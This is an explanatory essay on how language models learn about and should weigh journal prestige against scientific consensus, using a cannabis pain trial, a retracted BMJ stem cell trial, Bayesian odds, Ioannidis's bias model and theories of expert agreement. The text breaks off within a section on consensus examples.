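# How Language Models Should Weigh Publication Venue Against Scientific Consensus

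## Journals, consensus and how a language model learns about both

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text to continue a piece of text word by word. Chatbots run on such models, and people ask them medical and scientific questions every day. Many of the claims in the answers come from research papers, and a careful reader would want to know where a paper appeared and whether the field accepts its claims. The publication venue is the journal, conference or preprint server where a paper appears. The scientific consensus is the position on a question that the great majority of competent researchers in a field accept. Sometimes a well-regarded venue publishes a claim that the consensus does not support, and a model's answer then depends on how much weight the model gives each.

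Someone with chronic back pain might ask a chatbot whether a cannabis extract would help. In September 2025 *Nature Medicine*, a leading medical journal, published a trial by Karst, Meissner and colleagues (2025), *Full-spectrum extract from Cannabis sativa DKJ127 for chronic low back pain*. They randomly assigned 820 adults to an extract called VER-01 or a placebo. After 12 weeks, pain had fallen by 1.9 points on a scale of 0 to 10 with the extract and by 1.4 with the placebo, a difference they estimate at 0.6. About 54% of the extract group had at least a 30% drop in pain, against 40% on placebo. Side effects, mostly dizziness, sleepiness and nausea, led 17% of the extract group to stop treatment, against 3.5% on placebo. The manufacturer sponsored the trial, according to Scimex's *Cannabis-based medicine reduces chronic lower back pain*.

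However, NICE (2019), the body that writes treatment guidelines for the health service in England, tells doctors not to offer adults THC for chronic pain. THC is the main psychoactive compound in cannabis and the main active ingredient of VER-01. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *SIGN rejects opioids and medicinal cannabis for chronic pain in draft guidance* reports that Scotland's guideline body also advised against routine use of medicinal cannabis in a draft of February 2025. *Cannabis-based medicines for chronic neuropathic pain in adults* (Ateş, Welsch and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 trials with more than 2,100 adults for Cochrane, a research network that assesses medical evidence. Cochrane announced the result under the title *No clear evidence that cannabis-based medicines relieve chronic nerve pain*.

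A chatbot would answer poorly if it said "yes" and cited *Nature Medicine*, or said "no" and cited the guidelines. NICE published its advice 20 months before Karst and colleagues screened their first patient, and the Scottish draft came out seven months before their paper. The Cochrane review is newer, but it concerns nerve pain, and it found no clear evidence of relief, which is much weaker than finding that the drugs fail. Winfried Häuser, who co-wrote both the trial paper and the Cochrane review, said in a press release on EurekAlert! (2026) that most of the trials in the review were too poor to support firm conclusions. Karst and colleagues make much the same complaint about earlier cannabis research in their introduction, and give it as a reason for running a larger trial. The two teams therefore agree about the older evidence. The closest they come to a real conflict is the trial's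 result for the roughly 180 participants whose back pain had a nerve component, among whom the extract beat placebo by 1.5 points.

Not all official bodies oppose cannabis-based treatment for chronic pain. An international panel convened for a *BMJ* series made a weak recommendation to try non-inhaled cannabis when standard care fails, according to AusDoc's *Medicinal cannabis 'worth trialling for chronic pain'*. In June 2026 the manufacturer, Vertanical (2026), announced that Germany had authorised VER-01 for chronic low back pain. A well-informed doctor would probably tell the patient that one large, company-sponsored trial found a modest benefit, that earlier trials were too weak to settle the matter, and that some of the guidelines against the drug predate the trial. To give that answer, a model needs some understanding of what journal publication is worth and what a guideline is.

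### How a paper gets into print

Researchers submit a manuscript to a journal. An editor reads it and rejects it or sends it to reviewers, who are usually researchers from outside the journal's staff. The reviewers send back criticisms and a recommendation, the authors revise, sometimes through several rounds, and the editor accepts or rejects the result. After publication, databases such as Web of Science index the paper by recording its title, authors, abstract and references, so that people can find it and count its citations. Authors can also post a paper online as a preprint, before peer review or without ever seeking it.

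ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a set of recommendations from an international committee of medical editors, lets the editor of a peer-reviewed journal publish a manuscript without sending it out for review, or ignore the reviewers' advice. "Peer-reviewed" therefore describes how a journal generally works, not a fixed test that every item in it has passed.

Reviewers normally ask whether the method could answer the question, whether the statistics suit the data, and whether the conclusions follow from the reported results. They work from the manuscript, rarely see the raw data, and almost never repeat the research. However, ICMJE notes that some journals want an independent statistician to analyse a trial's data before acceptance, while others only ask authors to state whether outsiders can have the data.

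A trial in *The BMJ*, another leading medical journal, shows what peer review can miss. On 29 October 2025 the journal published a study of 396 heart attack patients, 136 of whom had received an infusion of stem cells. The study reported less heart failure in the treated group. According to Retraction Watch's *BMJ places expression of concern on heavily criticized stem cell paper* (2025), the psychologist Dorothy Bishop found that the paper described a trial of patients under 65, but its data file contained 127 people older than that. Another psychologist, Nick Brown, found a pattern in the records that repeated every 101 rows. Both findings required only the data file and no knowledge of cardiology. Bishop noted that the journal and its reviewers received this file only after two rounds of review.

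Two weeks after publishing the stem cell trial, *The BMJ* attached an expression of concern, which warns readers that a paper may be unreliable while the journal investigates. On 31 March 2026 it retracted the paper, formally notifying readers that they should no longer rely on it. BMJ Group's *The BMJ retracts stem cell trial* (2026) explains that neither the corresponding author nor the regulator could resolve the concerns, and credits the journal's policy of making data public with enabling readers to find the faults. Journals can also retract papers for reasons other than fraud. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, lists fraud as a ground, but Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* also mentions cases where nobody can verify who wrote the paper.

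The stem cell trial and the cannabis trial appeared a month apart. Both were large, late-stage (phase 3) trials published in famous journals, and both reported a benefit. In early November 2025, nobody could have predicted from the journals' names which trial would still be considered reliable a year later. *The BMJ*'s record would not have helped either, since Retraction Watch counted only 12 retractions there since 1989.

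### What the measures of prestige count

Researchers have opinions about which venues are best, and citation counts give those opinions a number. The best-known number is the impact factor. For 2025, Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines it as:

impact factor = (citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024)

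In Clarivate's example, a journal with 10 articles and 8 citations has an impact factor of 0.8. Citations to editorials and letters count in the numerator, although editorials and letters aren't counted in the denominator. Since 2025, Clarivate has excluded citations to and from retracted papers. Two such citations would have raised the small journal in the example from 0.8 to 1.0, while a handful made no visible difference to a journal with about a thousand articles.

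Google Scholar ranks venues by the h5-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* articles from the last five complete years have at least *h* citations each. In Google Scholar's example, five articles cited 17, 9, 6, 3 and 2 times give an *h* of 3, because four of them have at least three citations but only three have at least four. The index covers journals and selected conferences in computer science and engineering. It also responds to size differently from the impact factor, because publishing more papers can never lower a venue's h5-index, while a batch of rarely cited papers lowers its impact factor.

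Both numbers measure the attention a whole venue receives. A refuted paper can collect citations from the people refuting it. The impact factor began as a way to help choose journals for a citation index, and ICMJE now says it is widely misused as a proxy for research quality.

### Where consensus is written down

There is no register of scientific consensus, so people infer it from documents, above all systematic reviews. A systematic review is a study of studies, in which the reviewers fix their search and selection rules in advance so that they cannot simply pick the papers they like. *Cannabis-Based Products for Chronic Pain* (2026) is typical. It searched five databases, kept only randomised trials with a placebo group, had two people check each trial for bias and strength of evidence, and combined the results. It included 25 trials with 2,303 participants. Its search ended on 28 July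 2025, two months before the VER-01 paper appeared. That single trial enrolled more than a third as many people as the 25 trials combined, so the review was already missing a large piece of the published evidence when it came out in 2026.

A guideline goes beyond a review by turning evidence into advice. The panel writing it weighs benefits against harms, and often against cost, and can tell doctors not to offer a drug simply because nobody has shown that it works. "Do not offer" therefore doesn't mean that scientists agree the drug is useless. On cannabis and chronic pain, most researchers in the field would probably agree that the older trials were weak. A paper reporting one strong new trial does not contradict that.

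### What a model picks up in training

A language model meets science in two ways, and the earlier of them is pretraining. Developers gather a huge body of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so as to raise the probability of the token that really came next. In symbols, training lowers

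L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum runs over the text. Nothing in this expression stands for truth, and a false sentence contributes to the sum in exactly the same way as a true one.

Suppose the same opening words about stem cells and the heart occur 100 times in the collection, followed 80 times by "reduce heart failure" and 20 times by "remain unproven". If *p* is the probability the model gives to the more common ending, these passages add −80 log *p* − 20 log(1 − *p*) to the loss, which is smallest at *p* = 0.8. The model therefore learns the proportions in the text, regardless of what cardiologists think. Real training is more complex because the surrounding words also affect the prediction. A model can learn that journal articles read differently from forum posts, and that sentences near the word "retracted" continue differently. Developers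 also filter their data and train the model further on examples of good answers. But documents in the collection normally have no label showing how reliable they are, and a journal's name, if it appears, is just more text to predict. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state after training from its weights alone.

How often a claim appears in text is a bad guide to how much evidence supports it. The Scimex page on VER-01 reproduces a press release from Springer Nature, the company that publishes *Nature Medicine*. Newspapers and patient forums can repeat the same release, so a single trial can lead to many documents. Tone is also misleading, because press releases tend to sound confident while good reviews hedge many of their claims.

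Corrections appear late and in separate documents from the claims they correct. A copy of the web made in the first days of November 2025 could have contained the stem cell trial and its press coverage but no formal notice against it, because the journal had not yet issued one. That notice came quickly, but Retraction Watch's *Group gets second retraction of work on cardiac stem cell therapy* (2026) describes a 2023 paper that another journal retracted in December 2026, more than a year after a critic first raised concerns. Any training run before the retraction could have included it as an ordinary paper. Retraction notices are also short and usually outnumbered by copies of the claims they withdraw.

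### What retrieval adds

The other way is retrieval, in which a system fetches documents while it is answering. A search engine finds the passages that best match the user's question, and the software adds them to the model's input, often with a title, a date and the name of the source, before the model writes its answer. This helps with the problem of timing, since a search made today can find a notice issued yesterday. It also puts the venue's name beside the claim, which makes it harder to avoid the question of how much that name should count.

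A model that retrieves a claim may not retrieve its correction. Search engines look mainly for passages that match the question, so a question about stem cells can bring up a withdrawn paper on the subject. Two press sites have marked their coverage of the *BMJ* trial. Science Media Centre Spain's *Stem cell therapy is associated with a lower risk of heart failure* (2025) now has the word "Retraction" in its headline, and Scimex's *Could stem cell therapy help keep weak hearts beating* opens with the expression of concern. Below these warnings, both pages still describe the benefit as the researchers first reported it. Retrieval systems commonly split pages into short passages, so a model could receive the finding without the warning.

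### Two questions about weight

Experiments can show how language models weigh a paper's venue against scientific consensus. A researcher can give a model two conflicting passages, change only the journal named on one of them, and see whether the answer changes. Experiments of this general kind have found that models favour sources they know. Testing a model cannot settle how it should weigh the two, because that depends on facts about science, such as how often findings from prestigious journals hold up and how often a settled consensus turns out to be wrong, and on how evidence ought to change a belief. A model that strongly favours famous journals might be making a mistake, or it might be about right if a journal's fame predicts which findings last. Calling this preference a bias presupposes a standard, which for the patient with back pain would have to specify how far one sponsored trial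 of 820 people should move someone who started from the guidelines.

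## How far a single paper should change a belief

Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability theory, connects what someone believed before seeing a piece of evidence with what they should believe afterwards. The arithmetic is simplest with odds. A claim with probability p has odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Write T for "the claim is true", F for "the claim is false" and E for the evidence. The theorem gives

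P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) ÷ P(E)

and the same expression with F in place of T. Dividing the first by the second removes P(E) and leaves

P(T | E) ÷ P(F | E) = [P(T) ÷ P(F)] × [P(E | T) ÷ P(E | F)]

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. Goodman and Greenland (2007) write in *Assessing the Unreliability of the Medical Literature* that people commonly count a ratio above 20 as strong evidence and one of 3 to 5 as weak. When a paper contradicts a scientific consensus, the prior odds come from the consensus and the likelihood ratio from the paper.

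### The likelihood ratio of a positive finding

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this comes from the epidemiologist John Ioannidis. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, considered papers that report a statistically significant result. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. His formula has three quantities besides the prior odds:

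- α is the probability that a study finds an effect when none exists, usually 0.05.
- β is the probability that a study misses an effect that does exist. The study's power is 1 − β.
- u is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, through selective reporting, poor design, a change of outcome or fraud.

If the claim is true, the study detects the effect with probability 1 − β, and bias turns a share u of the misses into positive findings, which adds uβ. If the claim is false, chance produces a positive finding with probability α, and bias adds a share u of the remaining 1 − α. Therefore

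likelihood ratio = (1 − β + uβ) ÷ (α + u(1 − α))

Ioannidis wrote the result as a probability. Pauker (2005) showed in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* that it reduces to multiplying the prior odds by this ratio.

If 100 of 1,000 claims are true, each claim has a prior of 10%. With a power of 0.8, a false positive rate of 0.05 and no bias, studies detect 80 of the true claims and wrongly confirm 45 of the 900 false ones. A positive finding is then 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, and it is true 64% of the time (80 out of 125). If u is 0.3, bias turns 30% of the negative results into positive ones. This adds 6 true findings and about 257 false ones, so the ratio falls to 0.86 ÷ 0.335, or about 2.6, and the probability that a positive finding is true falls to 22%.

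A claim that contradicts a strong consensus starts with a lower probability, and how much lower depends on how the consensus came about. If the claim starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, a paper without bias raises the odds to 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%. With u at 0.3, the odds rise only to 2.6 to 99, or about 2.5%. The claim is still probably false in both cases.

The claim tested by the cannabis trial in *Nature Medicine* was more plausible beforehand, because the earlier evidence was weak but did not contradict it. Ioannidis assigned a u of 0.1 to a well-run randomised trial, which gives a ratio of 5.7. A doctor who had put the chance that the extract works at 30% would raise it to about 71%, or only to 52% if they thought the manufacturer's sponsorship justified a u of 0.3.

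### The dispute over priors and bias

Ioannidis chose values for several kinds of study and concluded that most published findings are false. The table shows four of his cases. Goodman and Greenland calculated the last column without the bias term.

| Kind of study | Prior | u | After a positive finding | Same, without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run randomised trial | 50% | 0.1 | 85% | 94% |
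| Meta-analysis combining good trials | 67% | 0.3 | 85% | 97% |
| Large exploratory study of disease risks | 9% | 0.3 | 20% | 62% |
| Search through thousands of genes | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.15% | 0.4% |

Nobody had measured the prior probabilities that Ioannidis assigned to study designs. Goodman and Greenland pointed out that findings ended up with more than a 50% chance of being true only for designs he had started at 50% or more. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that nobody can know such probabilities.

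Goodman and Greenland also thought u covered too many different practices. They imagined a trial of a heart drug that finds no clear effect on deaths (p = 0.20) but a strong effect on heart function (p = 0.001). The researchers might play down the result on deaths, leave it out, or manipulate the data until the drug seems to save lives. Only the last invents evidence for an effect the trial did not find, but Ioannidis's model applies the same penalty to all three. The penalty is also severe, since a u of 0.3 raises the rate of false positives from 5% to 34%. With that much bias and a power of 0.95, the likelihood ratio can never exceed 3.2, however small the p-value.

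Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, defended the bias term, u. He cited many studies that found bias across research designs, and said that refutation rates matched his model better than one without bias. He also concluded that even a study with perfect power and no chance errors can make a claim more likely true than false only if u is smaller than the prior odds. For a claim with a 1% prior, u would have to be below about 0.01.

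Jager and Leek (2013), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, tried to replace the assumptions with data. They collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of 77,430 papers in four leading medical journals and one epidemiology journal. When there is no real effect, p-values below 0.05 should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. When there is one, more of them should be close to zero. They fitted a mixture of these two patterns to the p-values and estimated that 14% of the significant results were false.

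According to Scientific American's *Biomedical research*, Ioannidis replied that the five journals were unrepresentative, with more than ten times the usual share of trials and systematic reviews, and that abstracts leave out much of the story. Jager and Leek's own simulations showed that their method underestimates the share of false findings if researchers run 20 tests and report only the smallest p-value. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, addressed some of the criticisms by using only clinical trials and one p-value per abstract. They estimated that at most 13% of the findings were false, with a 95% interval for that maximum from 8% to 21%. They also found clear signs that journals favour significant results, which exaggerates the reported effects.

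These estimates make it hard to maintain that most trials in leading medical journals report effects that don't exist. However, they are averages, and a claim against the consensus starts out less plausible than the average claim. If 14% of findings are false and there is no bias, the formula implies that the claims tested had a typical prior of about 28%. If the bias term u is 0.3, the prior has to be about 70%. Either way, these were mostly plausible claims, so the 86% success rate doesn't apply to a claim with a prior of 1%.

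In *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that an effect is almost never exactly zero, and that many papers do not make claims precise enough to be true or false. He would rather ask how large an effect is and how much it varies. These questions suit the cannabis trial, because a patient would want to know whether 0.6 points on a 10-point pain scale is worth the dizziness, and could not decide that from the probability that "the drug works", however high. The odds calculation still makes sense for a sharper claim, such as a benefit of at least one point.

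### What the journal's name adds

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the claims in a stronger journal hold up when other researchers test them, and 45% of those in a weaker one. The odds that a claim holds up are then 60 to 40 in the stronger journal and 45 to 55 in the weaker one, a ratio of about 1.8. The next table applies this factor to the earlier examples, treating the first set of results as those for the weaker journal.

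| Prior | u | In the weaker journal | In the stronger journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 64% | 77% |
| 10% | 0.3 | 22% | 34% |
| 1% | 0 | 14% | 23% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 2.5% | 4.5% |

None of the four claims crosses 50%. A factor of 1.8 raises a claim past 50% only if its probability would have been between about 35% and 50% in the weaker journal. To bring the unbiased 1% claim to even odds, the factor would have to be above 6, which means that about 84% of the stronger journal's claims would have to hold up, compared with 45% of the weaker journal's. By contrast, a second independent study with the same power and no bias would multiply the odds by another 16 and bring the claim to 72%.

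Pauker notes that a doctor treating a serious disease with a fairly safe drug may reasonably act on a probability well below 50%. A move from 14% to 23% could affect that decision, even though the claim is still probably false.

This calculation also uses replication as a stand-in for truth. A real effect can fail to replicate if the second study is too small, and a false one can replicate if both teams make the same mistake. Replication is still a demanding test. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of links between genes and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied three or more times, only six replicated consistently.

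The p-value studies do not give a reliable factor for individual journals. Jager and Leek gave *The Lancet* the highest rate of false findings among their five journals, at 19%. Schimmack and Bartoš gave it the lowest rate among theirs, at 7%. They estimated 12% for *PLoS Medicine*, which they included as a less selective journal, but the interval ran from 5% to 54%. Replication records are a more direct test of how journals differ.

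### When editors prefer surprising results

Even an accurate success rate for a journal would be hard to use, because it depends both on how plausible the journal's claims were at the start and on how good its evidence is. Suppose a famous journal publishes surprising claims, with a prior of 5%, but requires careful methods that keep u down to 0.1. An ordinary journal publishes safer claims, with a prior of 20%, but allows a u of 0.3. With a power of 0.8, about 23% of the positive findings in the famous journal are true, compared with 39% in the ordinary one. But for any particular claim, a positive finding in the famous journal is stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 5.7 instead of 2.6. A model that ranked the journals by success rate would therefore give more weight to the weaker evidence.

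The editors' taste for surprise is real. Gelman (2014), in *Statistics and the crisis of scientific replication*, complains that top psychology journals routinely publish implausible claims because p is below 0.05. His examples include a paper claiming evidence of extrasensory perception and another claiming that women were three times as likely to wear red or pink at certain stages of the menstrual cycle. A reader who knows that a journal likes such claims should not treat publication there as a sign that the claim was plausible to begin with.

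Selection also affects which results people see. Ioannidis (2019) reports that 96% of biomedical abstracts that give p-values include one of 0.05 or less. Suppose ten teams each test the same claim with a power of 0.8 and no bias. If the claim is true, at least one team will almost certainly find the effect. If it is false, the chance that at least one finds it anyway is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A reader who learns only that some team found the effect therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, not 16.

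Ioannidis concluded from this that findings in crowded fields are less reliable. Goodman and Greenland answered that a single study, taken alone, has the same ratio of 16 however many teams are at work, and that the other teams' negative results lower the odds. They are right about a study a reader picks without knowing its result. But editors and reporters often pick studies because of their results, so someone who follows the journals and the news is closer to the situation Ioannidis described.

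### What remains once the details are known

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* begins with a man called Arthur, who hears surprising claims about rocks. He gives 90% to one from a famous geologist and 10% to one from a teenage delinquent. Neither speaker offers a reason, so Arthur can only go by who they are. If they had explained their reasoning, he could have judged that instead. One fact screens off another when, once someone knows the first, learning the second no longer changes the probability. With D for the details of a study and J for the journal, complete screening off means

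P(T | D, J) = P(T | D)

For example, suppose that 70% of findings from large studies hold up and 20% of findings from small ones do, whichever journal publishes them. The two hypothetical journals would then have their success rates of 60% and 45% if large studies made up 80% of the stronger journal's studies and 50% of the weaker one's. Readers who know only the journal should trust the stronger one more. Once they know that a study is large, they should give its finding a 70% chance of holding up in either journal, and should trust it far more than a small study's finding, even if the large study is in the weaker journal and the small one is in the stronger.

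In the formula, a larger sample lowers β, while a sound design and preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan of analysis before they see the data, lower u. An exact p-value can matter more than any of these. Under Goodman and Greenland's assumptions, a p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds by 2.7, which raises a claim that starts with a 1% probability to just under 3%. A p-value of 0.001 multiplies the odds by 99 and raises the same claim to 50%. This difference is much larger than the factor of 1.8 between the two hypothetical journals.

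In practice, a journal's name still tells readers something after they have read the paper, because they rarely know everything that editors and reviewers knew. A journal that has an independent statistician reanalyse each trial's data gives readers some assurance that they cannot get from the paper. The name is also more informative to a reader with little other information, such as a language model that has retrieved only an abstract. But better information should override it. For the stem cell trial in *The BMJ*, a look at the data file was enough to outweigh the journal's reputation.

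### A claim that readers can check for themselves

A single paper can change a belief most in mathematics, because a reader can check a proof completely. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take time proportional to n² and n³ respectively, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements. Computer scientists therefore adopted the hypotheses that no method could bring the exponents below 2 and 3, and used them to argue that many other problems were hard too.

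*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both hypotheses with methods that take time proportional to n^1.9992 for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Earlier researchers had converted both problems into one about finding triangles in networks, to show that the triangle problem was hard. The paper presents a faster method for a version of the triangle problem, which the old conversions turn into faster methods for 3SUM and APSP. The triangle method multiplies two long, thin grids of numbers but computes only the entries it needs, by cutting unnecessary steps from a 1982 algorithm.

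Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm while working on a problem in cryptography, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. A false statement has no correct proof, so the evidence could be misleading only if the authors and the software all missed an error. If the chance of that were one in 10,000, the likelihood ratio would be about 10,000, which would raise the probability of a claim with a 1% prior to 99%.

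The paper came out as a preprint. For a reader who has checked the proof, a journal's acceptance would add almost no evidence that it is correct, and it doesn't matter that an AI model found the algorithm. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month and gave readers an easier argument to check. People who can't follow either proof still have to rely on the Lean verification and on experts who have read the papers.

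Outsiders cannot fully check a clinical trial. They can find faults in its data file, but a file without faults does not prove that the researchers treated the patients as they described.

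## When agreement among scientists is strong evidence

When outsiders can't fully check a claim, they usually look at whether experts agree. Agreement can outweigh any single study, because a mistake in one laboratory is unlikely to turn up in fifty others by chance. But agreement can mislead if all fifty laboratories relied on the same faulty test or famous paper.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting a majority in 1785. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, covers a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. In the simplest version, every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. For an odd number of voters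 n, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n ÷ 2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is 0.6, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time.

Under the same assumptions, even a narrow majority would be strong evidence. Each vote multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and opposing votes cancel out, so a split of 55 to 45 would turn even odds into 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. Yet hardly anyone would call a scientific question settled by that split. The specialists have read the same papers and used the same instruments, so their votes are not independent. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) argues that the theorem's two premises, competence and independence, are in fundamental tension. Shared training and evidence make experts competent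 but also lead them into the same errors.

### How many independent experts there are

Suppose that n experts each estimate a quantity. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the experts' average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

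effective number of independent sources = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

100 experts with a correlation of 0.3 count as about three independent experts, since 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) is about 3.3. Adding experts soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

| Correlation | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
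| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that when errors have a joint normal distribution, a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) notes that a panel of less expert but independent judges can beat a panel of better judges whose errors are correlated. In the example above, seven independent amateurs whose errors had twice the variance would have a slightly more accurate average than the 100 experts.

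The formula is only a rough guide to a real field. It describes numerical estimates, not yes-or-no verdicts. It treats all experts as equally skilled and equally correlated, whereas scientists tend to cluster around laboratories and schools of thought. It also assumes that errors average to zero. If a faulty instrument pushes every estimate up by 10%, adding more experts will not remove the error. Nobody can measure ρ directly while the right answer is unknown, so the value of 0.3 is an illustration.

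An effective number of three can still be very strong evidence. In the odds calculation for a single paper, a good study without bias multiplied the odds by 16. Three independent studies of that quality would multiply them by 16³, or 4,096. One equally good study pointing the other way would divide that by 16, leaving a factor of 256. Agreement outweighs the single study here because three independent tests support it, whether three scientists or 3,000 accept the result.

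### Whether the numbers count

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including credentials
- signs of interests or bias
- the experts' track records

Among the kinds of evidence Goldman discusses for judging experts, a scientific consensus is a form of agreement, and publication in a selective journal is a kind of third-party appraisal. Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Most people cannot predict an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day to see whether the astronomer was right. On the role of experts' interests, he cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions,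 compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

Goldman is warier of counting experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If X and Y both believe a claim H, the likelihood ratio from their agreement is

[P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | H true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X | H false)]

If scientist Y always agrees with scientist X, whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement adds no evidence for X's claim. The same is true if Y agrees 80% of the time regardless of whether the claim is true. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could do this by running a separate experiment or by looking for flaws in X's reasoning.

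Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey developed a fuller objection in 2013, which Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates with students taking a logic exam. Chad copies an answer from Beth. If he checked her working, or at least made sure she was good at logic, his agreement seems to give an onlooker some evidence. If he copied blindly, Lackey says, he was being irrational and was never Beth's equal as a source, so no special rule about dependence is needed.

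Barnett describes a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, and one person judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. The millions say the chicken is male and the one person says it is female. An onlooker should give the two answers equal weight, even if the millions never met and each discovered the method alone. Barnett concludes that the strength of the evidence depends on whether someone could have predicted the agreement. If Chad has a 50% chance of catching and correcting any mistake Beth makes, he is certain to agree with her when she is right but only 50% likely to agree when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that she is right. If Beth is right five times out of six, the probability that their shared answer is right rises from 83% to 91%.

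This account is consistent with the correct part of Lackey's objection, which is that a scientist who has examined a colleague's work adds evidence. It also explains why a field of honest, separate laboratories can be wrong if they all use the same method.

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence than complete agreement. If each of 100 experts independently had a 95% chance of accepting a true claim, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 0.6%. Perfect agreement in a large group therefore suggests that people are copying each other or that dissenters are afraid to speak.

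### When knowledge explains the agreement

Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, starts from the fact that scientists can agree for many reasons. They might know the answer, but they might also be lucky, share a bias, or want to present a united front. Miller argues that knowledge is probably the best explanation when three conditions hold, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

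- The scientists share standards of evidence, basic concepts and any formal methods, so they are agreeing to the same thing.
- Varied lines of evidence appear to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The scientists are socially diverse, with different backgrounds, employers and financial interests.

Delegates at a 1994 United Nations conference on population in Cairo agreed on a document that used terms such as "family planning", which groups could interpret differently. On Miller's account, such an agreement would fail the condition of shared standards. To show why varied evidence is not enough, he imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by both population studies and chemistry. If people then learned that tobacco companies had funded all the research, the funding would explain the agreement better than the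 truth of the claim would.

*What is future-proof science?* (Vickers, 2022) proposes a way to identify lasting scientific claims without examining the evidence for them. As Vickers summarizes it in Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, a claim is safe from later reversal if at least 95% of relevant scientists would state it without hedging and call it an established scientific fact, and if their community is large, international and diverse. He argues that scientists reach that level of agreement only when the evidence is massive, and that no claim meeting the test has ever been overturned.

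That record is impressive if correct, but it does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If 100 independent claims had passed the test and none had been overturned, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Many well-supported claims are also recent, so opponents have had little time to overturn them. And a vague requirement such as diversity makes it easy to decide, after a consensus collapses, that the consensus never qualified.

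### One consensus that held and two that failed

Miller's example of a sound consensus is that HIV causes AIDS. A few scientists dissented, but the claim has guided research, treatment and prevention for decades. The evidence is varied. People who received infected blood developed AIDS, and drugs designed to block the virus greatly reduced deaths. Researchers in many countries, with different employers and interests, accept the claim. This consensus easily passes Miller's test, and almost certainly Vickers's too.

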